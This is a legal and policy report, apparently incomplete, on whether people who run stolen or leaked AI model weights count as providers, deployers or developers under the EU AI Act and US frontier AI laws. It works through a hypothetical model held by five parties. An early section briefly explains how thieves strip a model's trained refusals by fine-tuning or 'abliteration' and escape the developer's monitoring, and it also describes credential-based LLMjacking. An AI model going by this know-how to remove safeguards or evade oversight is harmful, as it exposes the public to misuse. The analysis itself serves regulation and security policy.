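# The legal status of people who deploy stolen or leaked AI models

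## What counts as a stolen or leaked model, and how often has one been deployed?

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers. Producing them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their best models secret. If somebody steals or leaks the numbers, other people can run, sell or alter the model, and the company that trained it has no technical means of stopping them. AI laws in the European Union and the United States impose duties on people in named roles, such as the "provider" or "developer" of a model. It is unclear whether a person who runs a stolen copy fills any of those roles. No known court ruling or official guidance deals with a stolen model, so most answers are inferred from definitions that legislators seem to have written with a willing developer in mind.

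In this report, the "original developer" is the company that trained the model and did not consent to the copy. An "unauthorised operator" is anyone who runs, offers or passes on a model with stolen or leaked weights. We use "operator" instead of "deployer" because "deployer" has a fixed meaning in the EU's AI Act.

### Weights, and why a copy runs without its developer

A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model has learned, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. During training, a program makes predictions across an enormous body of text, compares each with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed once training stops. To answer a question, the computer turns it into numbers, combines them with the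 weights layer by layer, and produces the reply one fragment of a word at a time. This requires the weights, a much smaller program that describes how the layers fit together, and chips with enough memory, but no contact with the company that trained the model.

A finished model is effectively a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, argues that gaining access to that file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, makes a narrower claim in a footnote, that in some cases, though not all, a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. This caution is sensible, because a frontier model needs a cluster of expensive chips to run at useful speed, and the thief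 may lack the matching software or have only part of the file. But these obstacles add to the cost of running a model, which is far lower than the cost of training one.

"Functionally equivalent" also describes capability, not legal status. Someone with a copy of a model can do nearly everything with it that its trainer can, but did not train it, and some legal definitions depend on whether a person trained the model.

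Customers of an ordinary AI service never have access to the model's weights. They send questions to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only the answers. The company running the service can therefore inspect the traffic, filter it and close accounts. CBS News reported that in 2026, after people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

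The developer loses these controls when a copy runs on someone else's hardware. It can't monitor use because it receives no record of the questions, and its corrections reach only the machines on which somebody chooses to install them. It can withdraw a hosted model by switching off a server, but to withdraw a copied one it would have to persuade every holder to delete a file that takes one command to duplicate. Hardware might one day change this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing weights in tamper-resistant modules and using them in secure enclaves, so that, in principle, a file taken from the developer would be unreadable. The paper lists both as work for the field to do.

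A model's safeguards do little to restrain someone who has stolen it. Some are filters that run separately on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights doesn't take the filters. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights themselves. These are included in the stolen copy, but the holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Another technique, called "abliteration", edits the weights to suppress refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model people can take home are "effectively meaningless". He was speaking of models that developers publish on purpose, but the same technical point applies to stolen copies.

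Fine-tuning also has many harmless uses, such as teaching a general model the vocabulary of a hospital or a bank. It matters for legal status because it leaves the holder with weights that differ from the original developer's.

### Theft, leaks and three things that resemble them

Theft of weights means that someone with no right of access copies the file, typically by breaking into a network. A leak means that someone with lawful access, perhaps an employee, a customer or an approved researcher, passes the file on without permission. A case is harder to classify when an outsider pays an employee to copy the weights. For most purposes the distinction is unimportant, because the developer has not consented to the new holder in either case. But it may matter in law whether the developer had already supplied the model to someone, which is often true of a leaked model and need not be true of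 a stolen one.

In an open-weight release, the developer chooses to publish a model's weights under a licence. It then loses practical control of the model much as it would after a theft. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland for Bloomberg, reports a blog post in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of such models that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" or "monitor their usage". But a developer that chooses to publish can first test the model, write documentation and set licence terms, and a legislator can attach duties to the moment of publication. In a theft, the developer controls no such moment. Someone who downloads a published model and then breaks its licence may face a claim from the developer, but does not hold a stolen model in the sense used here.

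Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. The copier puts a large number of questions to a "parent" model and uses the answers to train a "student" model. The practice is in dispute between the United States and China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said the government had evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled American models to build its Kimi K3, but China has rejected claims of unfair distillation (Shepard and Eastland). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if every such accusation is true, distillation falls outside the subject because the distiller has trained a new model with new weights and is clearly its developer.

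Stolen account access is by far the most visible of the criminal practices. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, an attacker uses somebody else's password, access key or unprotected server to run a model at the victim's expense. Google's incident responders had seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and cumulative charges of $1 million at some organisations, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Resellers now specialise in stolen access. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 external requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

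Headlines about stolen models need careful reading before anyone counts them as thefts of weights. Symantec's researchers, for example, wrote of "the stolen model" when they meant a model that an intruder was using remotely. In LLMjacking, the weights stay on the owner's machines, and once the owner revokes the key or closes the server, the intruder loses access and has no copy of the model.

### The record of thefts and leaks

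The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report is about as authoritative a statement of the public record as exists. It is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. But thefts could have gone undetected or undisclosed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government investigating the theft may want it to. A foreign intelligence service that ran a stolen model on its own machines would have no reason to tell anyone.

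Leaks, by contrast, have happened publicly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites where copies and download tools appeared, and continued to give researchers access. By then hobbyists were running the model on their own computers. In July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

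The second well-known case began in late January 2024, when an anonymous account uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. Mistral did not fight the upload. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider attribution. Users then made and shared altered versions.

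Both episodes are compatible with the most natural reading of the finding on theft. In each, the file seems to have got out through someone who had received it lawfully, not through a break-in to the developer's systems. So people have run leaked models widely and openly at least twice, but nobody has publicly confirmed the deployment of a stolen one.

Neither leak shows how today's AI laws would treat the people involved, because both happened before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. LLaMA was also small by the measure those laws use, the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP). Its largest version had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 1.4 trillion word fragments. Multiplying those two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is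 about one eighteenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the class with the heaviest duties for general-purpose models.

The nearest thing to a theft of weights since December 2025 is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, it said that the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and what *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises as "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of customers. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, quotes the company's phrase as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

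The theft of a working model has not been confirmed here. In these accounts, Fireworks has not publicly identified the models, and an incomplete set of weights may not run at all. Since the company's business is serving open models, some of the files may have been customers' fine-tuned versions of weights that anyone can download, although this is a guess. David adds that Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, which suggests that weights were not the main target. The episode still shows that thieves can look for weights at hosting companies as well as at developers. It also shows that a company's first denial may be wrong, since Fireworks's statement that nobody had touched its models stood for about a month.

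On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). Khanna argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI at a click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and there is no known public reply to the letters. The letters are not evidence that a theft took place, but because they ask about attempts as well as successes, full answers would give a better idea of how often theft happens than the public record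 does. Alper described known cases of stolen weights as few, compared with numerous reports of distillation.

Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important item on their list. Several of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, so RAND had the work independently reviewed. *Certified Safe* cites earlier RAND research for the view that even large investments in security may not keep out the best-resourced states. These concerns don't establish a measured probability, but they are a reason to settle the legal position before a case arises.

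### Rules for models, rules for uses

AI laws contain two kinds of rules, and theft affects them differently. A model rule applies because of a property of the model itself, usually the amount of computation used to train it. The duties it imposes, such as testing or documenting the model, apply regardless of how people use the model. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) are model rules, as are those in SB 53. *Certified Safe* proposes a stricter rule that would allow developers to train or deploy a frontier model only after they had reasonably demonstrated its safety.

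A use rule applies because of what somebody does. Sorting job applicants with software is generally a high-risk use under the AI Act, whether the software contains a frontier model or a less capable one. Ordinary fraud law is also a use rule in the sense that a swindler commits the same offence with a chatbot as with a telephone.

Both kinds of rule seem well suited to stolen models. Theft does not change how much computation was used to train a frontier model, so the model rule still applies. A use rule applies wherever the model came from. But both rules need a person who can be required to write a safety report or pay a fine, so legislators define roles and assign the duties to whoever fills them.

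The definitions describe acts: training a model, supplying it to others, putting one's own name on it, and using it under one's own authority. Ordinarily, one company trains the model and supplies it under its own name, and its customers use it with permission. After a theft, one party has trained the model, a stranger supplies it, and a third party may use it without knowing where it came from. Each definition then has to be compared with what each party did.

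### Model M and five people who hold it

An invented example makes the definitions easier to test. A Californian company has trained Model M with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has never released the weights. That is thirty times the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk and three times the 10^26 FLOP at which SB 53 begins to apply to a model's developer. Five people or bodies obtain a copy without the company's consent:

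1. The fraud group is a criminal organisation abroad. It runs Model M privately to write scam messages and offers it to nobody else.
2. The chat company is a business outside both the EU and the US. It sells a chat service built on Model M to Europeans, under its own brand.
3. The uploader is an anonymous person who posts the weights on the internet for anyone to download free of charge.
4. The recruitment firm is an EU business. It takes the uploader's file and builds it into a tool for assessing job applicants.
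5. The intelligence agency belongs to a foreign state and uses Model M for its own purposes.

All five have the same model weights, and none of them originally trained the model. The chat company and the uploader both supply the model to others, but only the chat company charges for it. The recruitment firm may believe it downloaded a legitimate open-weight model. It is also the only one of the five with a known address in the EU, where a regulator could write to it.

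## Is someone who deploys a stolen model a "provider" or "deployer" under the EU AI Act?

Someone who builds a stolen model into a product and offers it to Europeans is almost certainly the provider of that product. It is much less certain whether they are also the provider of the model inside it. This matters because the Act places its duties for the most capable models, such as testing them for systemic risk, only on the model's provider.

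The Act regulates models and "AI systems" separately, but contains no general definition of "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two terms is often ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, a file of stolen weights is a model, and a chat website that runs the file is a system. No court has to adopt the proposal, but it fits how the Act uses the terms.

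### What makes someone the provider of a model

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, defines a model's provider as the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

Development is the hardest condition for an unauthorised operator to meet. None of the five holders of Model M trained it. The words "has … developed" extend the definition to a company that commissions a model from somebody else, an example given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But a person who pays a hacker or an employee for a copy has commissioned the theft of an existing model, not the development of one. In every example in Section 3.1.1 of the guidelines, the provider developed the model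 or had others develop it. In one, a developer uploads its model to a repository run by another company, and the Commission names the developer as the provider. Hosting somebody else's model is therefore evidently not enough to make a company its provider.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's examples in Section 3.1.2 include access through an API, a download from a public repository and a chatbot on a website. The chat company's service closely matches the chatbot example.

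The uploader's free download resembles the repository example, but free supply counts only if it is part of a commercial activity. The guidelines refer to the Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a general notice on EU product rules, which in principle does not treat occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial. A person who posts one file anonymously, for no gain, looks more like a hobbyist than a trader. This would change if the uploader earned advertising revenue from the download page or used the file to attract customers to a paid service.

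The fraud group doesn't supply Model M to anyone, but one of the Commission's examples could be stretched to cover it. Under this example, the Commission treats a model as on the market when someone uses it for internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU, and scams plainly affect their victims' rights. However, the example seems to derive from recital 97 of the Act, which concerns a developer's internal use of its own model, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires "supply".

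The last condition is that the provider uses its own name or trademark. The English text leaves some doubt about whether this applies to models as well as systems, but when the Commission quotes the definition in Section 3.1, it shortens the sentence so that it applies to both. The chat company meets the condition because it sells under its own brand. It is less clear whether the uploader does. A pseudonym can probably count as a name, since otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by staying anonymous. However, an uploader who labels the file with the Californian company's name has used the victim's name instead of their own.

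### A narrow reading and a purposive one

On a narrow reading, a provider must meet every condition, and an unauthorised operator never meets the development condition. If the Californian company that developed Model M has never released it, the model has no provider on this reading, because only the chat company placed it on the market and the chat company did not develop it.

The wording supports this reading, because the definition joins developing and placing on the market with "and". Article 25 also supports it, because it allows a business that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system to become that system's provider. The legislators wrote no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, although they knew how to make a non-developer a provider. Providers also face fines, and courts are reluctant to stretch a definition when doing so could expose someone to a penalty.

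On a purposive reading, whoever places the model on the EU market under their own name is its provider, and the word "develops" describes only how someone normally becomes one. The EU's Court of Justice regularly interprets legislation by its context and objectives as well as its words. The model rules are meant to ensure that someone documents each general-purpose model in use in the EU and assesses the risks of the most capable ones. The narrow reading would leave a thief with fewer duties than a company that had trained the same model honestly.

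The best support for the purposive reading is in the Commission's own treatment of models that reach the EU indirectly.

### Models first supplied outside the EU

A developer may first supply its model to a business outside the EU, which then builds the model into a system and puts that system on the EU market. In section 3.1.3 of the guidelines, the European Commission considers that the model has then reached the EU market too. The developer is normally the model's provider, but if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the business that built the system is the provider instead.

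This rule fits theft badly because it assumes that the developer has made the model available to someone, which the victim of a break-in has not done. Applied literally, it could even make the victim responsible for the chat company's product, since a company that keeps its weights secret might never have publicly barred Europeans from using them.

The Commission is unlikely to want that result. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for AI companies, quotes the Commission's separate transparency guidelines, under which "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger obligations. This concerns the output of AI systems, not the supply of models, and the firm notes that it is unclear what a provider must do to benefit from it. Other Commission guidance suggests that a restriction in the terms of use may not be enough. A developer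 whose weights were stolen has a much better case for avoiding obligations than one that relies on its terms of use.

A developer that keeps its weights secret from everyone also withholds them from the EU market. The chat company is therefore in much the same position as a business that received a model on the condition that it keep the model out of Europe, and ignored the condition. By analogy with the Commission's rule, the chat company becomes Model M's provider when it opens its service to Europeans. This is an inference, as the guidelines do not mention stolen models in their discussion of who is a provider.

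Under the Commission's rule, a business that did not develop a model can still be its provider when the developer has excluded the EU. The Commission's stated reason is "to ensure that all general-purpose AI models used in the Union comply", which applies equally to a stolen model.

But the same reasoning could make the recruitment firm the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk. If the uploader was not acting commercially, and posting the file therefore did not place Model M on the market, the firm's recruitment tool would be the first commercial product in the EU to contain the model. The definition of a provider does not depend on whether the firm knew that the file was stolen, although knowledge could affect the size of a fine.

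The narrow reading is closer to the text and is probably the safer prediction of how a court would rule, but the chat company should still expect the Commission to argue for the purposive reading. The Commission bases its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can revise the guidelines when practical experience calls for it, but in May 2026 the official download page still listed only the July 2025 text. Copies number the paragraphs differently, so section numbers are the more reliable reference.

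The answer may differ for leaked models, because the developer has often already supplied the model to someone. Mistral gave an early-access customer the model that later leaked as Miqu. If a developer did the same today with a customer in the EU, the delivery itself could place the model on the market and make the developer its provider. The leaker would then be spreading copies of a model that already had a provider.

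### When the model is already on sale in the EU

Now suppose that the Californian company, rather than keeping Model M to itself, sells Europeans access through a hosted service without releasing the weights. The company is then the model's provider, because offering access through an API counts as placing a model on the market. It is unclear whether someone who later supplies a stolen copy would be placing the same model on the market again.

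All but one of the Commission's examples in Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines describe a supply "for the first time". In Section 2.2, the Commission also treats a model as the same model throughout its development, availability and use. If "the model" means Model M in general, its first supply took place when the company opened its service, so the chat company cannot make a first supply.

EU product law supports the opposite conclusion. The *Blue Guide* applies "placing on the market" to each individual product, not to a whole type. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, similarly refers to "individual units" of the same type and model of high-risk AI system. If each copy of the weights is a separate unit, the stolen copy has never been on the market and the chat company is the first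 to supply it. But the comparison with physical goods is awkward because every download creates another copy, and the recital concerns AI systems rather than models.

For most products, a person who passes on goods already on the market is a distributor, with lighter duties than the manufacturer. The AI Act's definitions of "distributor" and "importer" cover only people who supply AI *systems*. A person who supplies a copy of a model already on the EU market, without building a system around it, may therefore have no role under the Act.

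This gap is less serious than the one for unreleased models, because the developer of a model already on sale should have documented it for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the model is unreleased, the AI Office may know very little about what the chat company is selling.

### Why the open-source exemption should fail

An uploader might attach an open-source licence to the stolen file and claim the exemption for open-source models. This claim fails for Model M because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The claim could matter for a model below the systemic-risk threshold, such as LLaMA.

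To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model needs a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. Its weights, architecture and usage information must be public, and nobody may charge for it. A leaked model can be public and free of charge, but it lacks a valid licence. Section 4.2.1 of the European Commission's guidelines describes a licence as a grant of permissions, which a thief has no right to give. The Commission also expects the licence to guarantee that the original provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict the model's use, and only the original developer can promise that. Meta, for instance, sent takedown notices after LLaMA leaked. Its non-commercial licence for researchers would not have qualified anyway.

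Copyright may not protect weights, in which case an uploader could argue that they needed no permission. But the exemption requires a licence, and the absence of copyright would not create one.

Even a successful claim to the exemption would remove only the duties to write technical documentation, to inform businesses that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, to appoint a representative. An unauthorised operator would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and would have almost no information from which to write the summary.

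### What a model provider owes, and what a thief could deliver

If an unauthorised operator is a model's provider, Articles 53 to 55 apply in full. The European Commission lists providers' duties in its published answers to questions about general-purpose models. The table compares those duties with what an operator who has only the weights could do.

| Duty | Could an operator perform it with only the weights? |
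|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | In part. The file reveals the architecture, but not the training process, the data or the energy used |
| Documentation for businesses that build on the model | In part. Tests can reveal capabilities and limits, but not where the data came from |
| Copyright policy | Only for training that the operator does later |
| Public summary of training content | No |
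| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it | Yes |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing (systemic risk) | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of risks (systemic risk) | In part. A chat company can control its own service, but an uploader cannot control downloaded copies |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents (systemic risk) | Yes, for its own service |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware (systemic risk) | Yes, for its own copy |

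The safety duties are easier to perform than the paperwork. Anyone who can run the model can test it, but summarizing the training content requires records that stayed with the original developer. Reporting the training computation is harder than testing but easier than summarizing the training content. The Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure, and one method uses the number of parameters and training examples. A thief can count the parameters in the model file but can't tell from it how much text the developer used.

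The Commission says in Section 5.3 of the guidelines that it does not expect providers to retrain models when information about the training data is unavailable, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. But this allowance covers only models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission seems unlikely to extend it to people who lack the records because they stole the model.

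Slaughter and May identifies a related problem in the rules on high-risk systems, under which a user can take over the provider's role. The firm sees "a degree of legal fiction" in this, because many of a provider's duties require knowledge or control that the new provider may not have. The problem is greater with a stolen model, since the original developer has no reason to help.

Provider status matters even for someone who cannot meet the obligations it brings, because it gives the Commission someone it can ask to reduce the model's risks or recall it from the market. Being unable to write a training summary does not excuse a provider from the requirement, so it is a reason to stop supplying the model.

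### Roles for people who build or use a system

The answer is clearer for AI systems. A person who builds a chat service around Model M has developed a system, even though someone else developed the model. If that person offers the service to Europeans under their own name, they meet every part of the definition of a system's provider. The definition does not require the provider to have obtained the components lawfully, and it would be strange if a manufacturer could escape product rules by using stolen parts.

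A Chinese court has also distinguished an app's developers from those of its underlying model. Sun and colleagues describe the case, in which the developers of the companion app AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the model's developers because the app's own components had elicited the material.

The Act also defines a "downstream provider" as the provider of a system that integrates a model, whether that provider supplies the model itself or obtains it from another entity "based on contractual relations". The chat company may fall outside this definition because it has no contract with the Californian company and, on the narrow reading, is not the model's provider.

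This would take away some of its rights but few of its duties. Under the guidelines, downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about a model's provider, and the Act entitles businesses that integrate a model to documentation about it. The duties for AI systems fall on "providers", a status that does not depend on a contract.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", other than for a personal, non-professional activity. "Authority" more plausibly means control over the system than a legal right to use it. If it meant a legal right, a thief could never be a deployer. The equally authentic German text refers to use *in eigener Verantwortung* ("on one's own responsibility"). A gang that decides what its copy of Model M does and answers to nobody else is using it on its own responsibility.

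Many of the people who ran LLaMA at home after the leak would not be deployers under today's rules, because of the exception for personal, non-professional use. The exception covers only use, so a hobbyist who starts selling access to a leaked model becomes a provider. Using a model for organised fraud is hard to describe as personal and non-professional, even though fraud is not a lawful profession.

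### Use from abroad, and uses outside the Act

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU. This last rule covers only systems, so a person abroad does not become the provider of a model merely because people use its output in the EU.

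The output rule is broad. In Slaughter and May's example, the original provider could fall within the Act if somebody makes a single piece of AI-generated content in the United States, India or China and shares it on social media in the EU. The Commission's statement about incidental and unauthorised use softens the rule for companies that did not intend a European audience, but it does not help a fraud group that chooses European victims and sends them the output itself.

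Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses them, and its wording is not limited to EU governments. An intelligence agency that uses Model M only to analyse intercepted messages is therefore outside the Act, even though it stole the model. If the agency also used the system for ordinary policing, or lent it to a state-owned company to draft commercial bids, those uses could bring the system back within the Act when their output reached the EU.

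Like the output rule, the exclusion refers to systems, not general-purpose models. This hardly matters for an agency that keeps its copy to itself, because it doesn't supply the model to anyone. An agency that released the weights in Europe through a front company would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

### Prohibited practices, transparency and high-risk uses

The Act's prohibitions apply to users as well as suppliers, regardless of who developed the model. Most have been in force since 2 February 2025. One bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Some AI-written scams could fall within it, especially where a chatbot deceives a victim over several weeks. A model that drafts one false email for a criminal to send is less clearly a system that itself "deploys" deception.

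In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. A user breaks them only by using a system to generate such material. A supplier can break them even if it doesn't intend this, if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

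A service built on a stolen model that generates images is at particular risk of breaking the ban. The Omnibus lists refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards, but a thief who copied only the weights lacks the developer's filters and may have removed the model's refusals. The supplier would have to build replacements to reduce that risk.

Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, and the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The chat company could meet both duties without the Californian company's records. Some methods of marking text slightly change which words the model selects,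 and someone who runs the weights controls that selection. Deployers have separate duties, including one to disclose deepfakes. That duty would apply to a fraud group that faked a relative's voice.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. From December 2027, the provider of a new recruitment tool will have to manage its risks, document it and meet standards for the data used to develop it. A firm with a stolen model could not show how the original developer had selected the training data, and it could not sign the written agreement with the model's supplier that Article 25 requires.

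A tool already in use by December 2027 may avoid these rules for some time. The amended Article 111 applies them to existing systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Recital 39 of the Omnibus describes the concession as covering systems "lawfully" placed on the market or put into service. A tool built on stolen weights could benefit if "lawfully" means only in compliance with the AI Act, but not if it also covers trade-secret and property law. The broader interpretation is harder to defend because the word does not appear in Article 111 itself.

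### The five holders of Model M

The table assumes that the Californian company has not placed Model M on the EU market.

| Holder | Provider of the model? | Role for an AI system | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud group | No, as it supplies the model to nobody | Deployer, if it targets people in the EU | Prohibited practices; disclosure of deepfakes |
| Chat company | No on the narrow reading, yes on the purposive one | Provider | Prohibited practices; transparency; Articles 53 to 55 if it is also the model's provider |
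| Uploader | Probably not | None for the weights alone | Probably none |
| Recruitment firm | Probably not, though the purposive reading could include it | Provider, and deployer when it uses the tool itself | Prohibited practices; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Intelligence agency | No | None, while its purposes are exclusively military, defence or national security | None |

The fraud group is not the provider of an AI system, even though it assembled the software that runs Model M. Someone who builds a system for their own use is its provider only if they use it in the EU, and the group operates outside the EU. If some of its members ran the system from a flat in Brussels, the group could be both provider and deployer.

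The uploader probably does more than anyone else to spread Model M, yet has the fewest duties. The uploader could be the model's provider only if they acted commercially and under a name of their own, and a court adopted the purposive reading. If the uploader packaged the weights with a program and a chat window, the package would be an AI system, and a commercial uploader could be its provider.

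The recruitment firm has the clearest obligations of the five, although it may be the only one that acted in good faith. It is the provider of a recruitment tool wherever the model came from, so it has the same duties as if it had bought a licence, but the theft affects its ability to perform them.

If Model M were already on sale in the EU, the chat company would have a stronger argument that it was not the model's provider, because it might not be the first to supply the model there. The recruitment firm could make the same argument. Both would still be providers of AI systems, since each has put a new system on the market or into use.

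## Is such a person a "developer" under US frontier AI laws?

Someone who only runs the copy or passes it on is almost certainly not a developer under these laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and each law defines a developer as someone who trained one. None of the three has a role like the AI Act's "deployer" for people who use a model that someone else trained. Their definitions are also tighter than the EU's, which leaves little room for the kind of argument that might make the chat company a provider in Europe.

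Congress has passed no equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, uses nearly the same definition as the states.

### Training as the test in California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the country's first frontier AI safety legislation, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations for that training. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training passed the same threshold.

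A stolen copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, because that definition depends on the history of the weights, which copying does not change. Model M's training took 3 × 10^26 operations, so the copy on the fraud group's machines qualifies. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on what a person has done, and nobody in the fraud group has trained anything.

The definition counts only the computing power that "the person" used for training, and the Californian company did all of Model M's training. The computing power that the fraud group uses to run the model doesn't count. A state lawyer might argue that whoever holds the model should answer for the computation that went into it, but the definition attributes that computation to the company that used it. The words "initiated the training" don't make the group a developer either, because they seem to be meant for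 a company whose training run is still in progress.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting somebody else use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The uploader's free download fits this definition better than the EU's "placing on the market", because California does not require a commercial activity. However, the uploader's duties stay the same, because the Act's rules on deployment apply only to frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the regulated group as entities that trained a frontier model or began to.

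The Act's instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes gives some support to a broader reading. But liberal construction helps when a word's meaning is in doubt, and a thief clearly did not train the model. The legislators also considered theft. They listed the exfiltration of weights among the incidents a developer may have to report and required the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, but they gave thieves no duties.

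Even the Act's central concept, "catastrophic risk," is limited to risks that arise from "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This definition does not cover a thief's use of the model, although it might cover a developer's careless storage.

### The revenue test

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report regularly to the state on risks from their internal use of models. A smaller frontier developer need only publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect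 the Act's whistleblower protections.

Most unauthorised operators would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. But the Act counts revenue of every kind, including affiliates' revenue, so the chat company could easily exceed the threshold if a large conglomerate owned it.

Passing the revenue test would not matter, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large one. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that ran a stolen copy of Model M would fall outside these rules, just as an individual would. Even if the law dropped the training test, the revenue test would delay coverage of a new business. A chat service that earned its first $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

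### A thief that has trained its own frontier model

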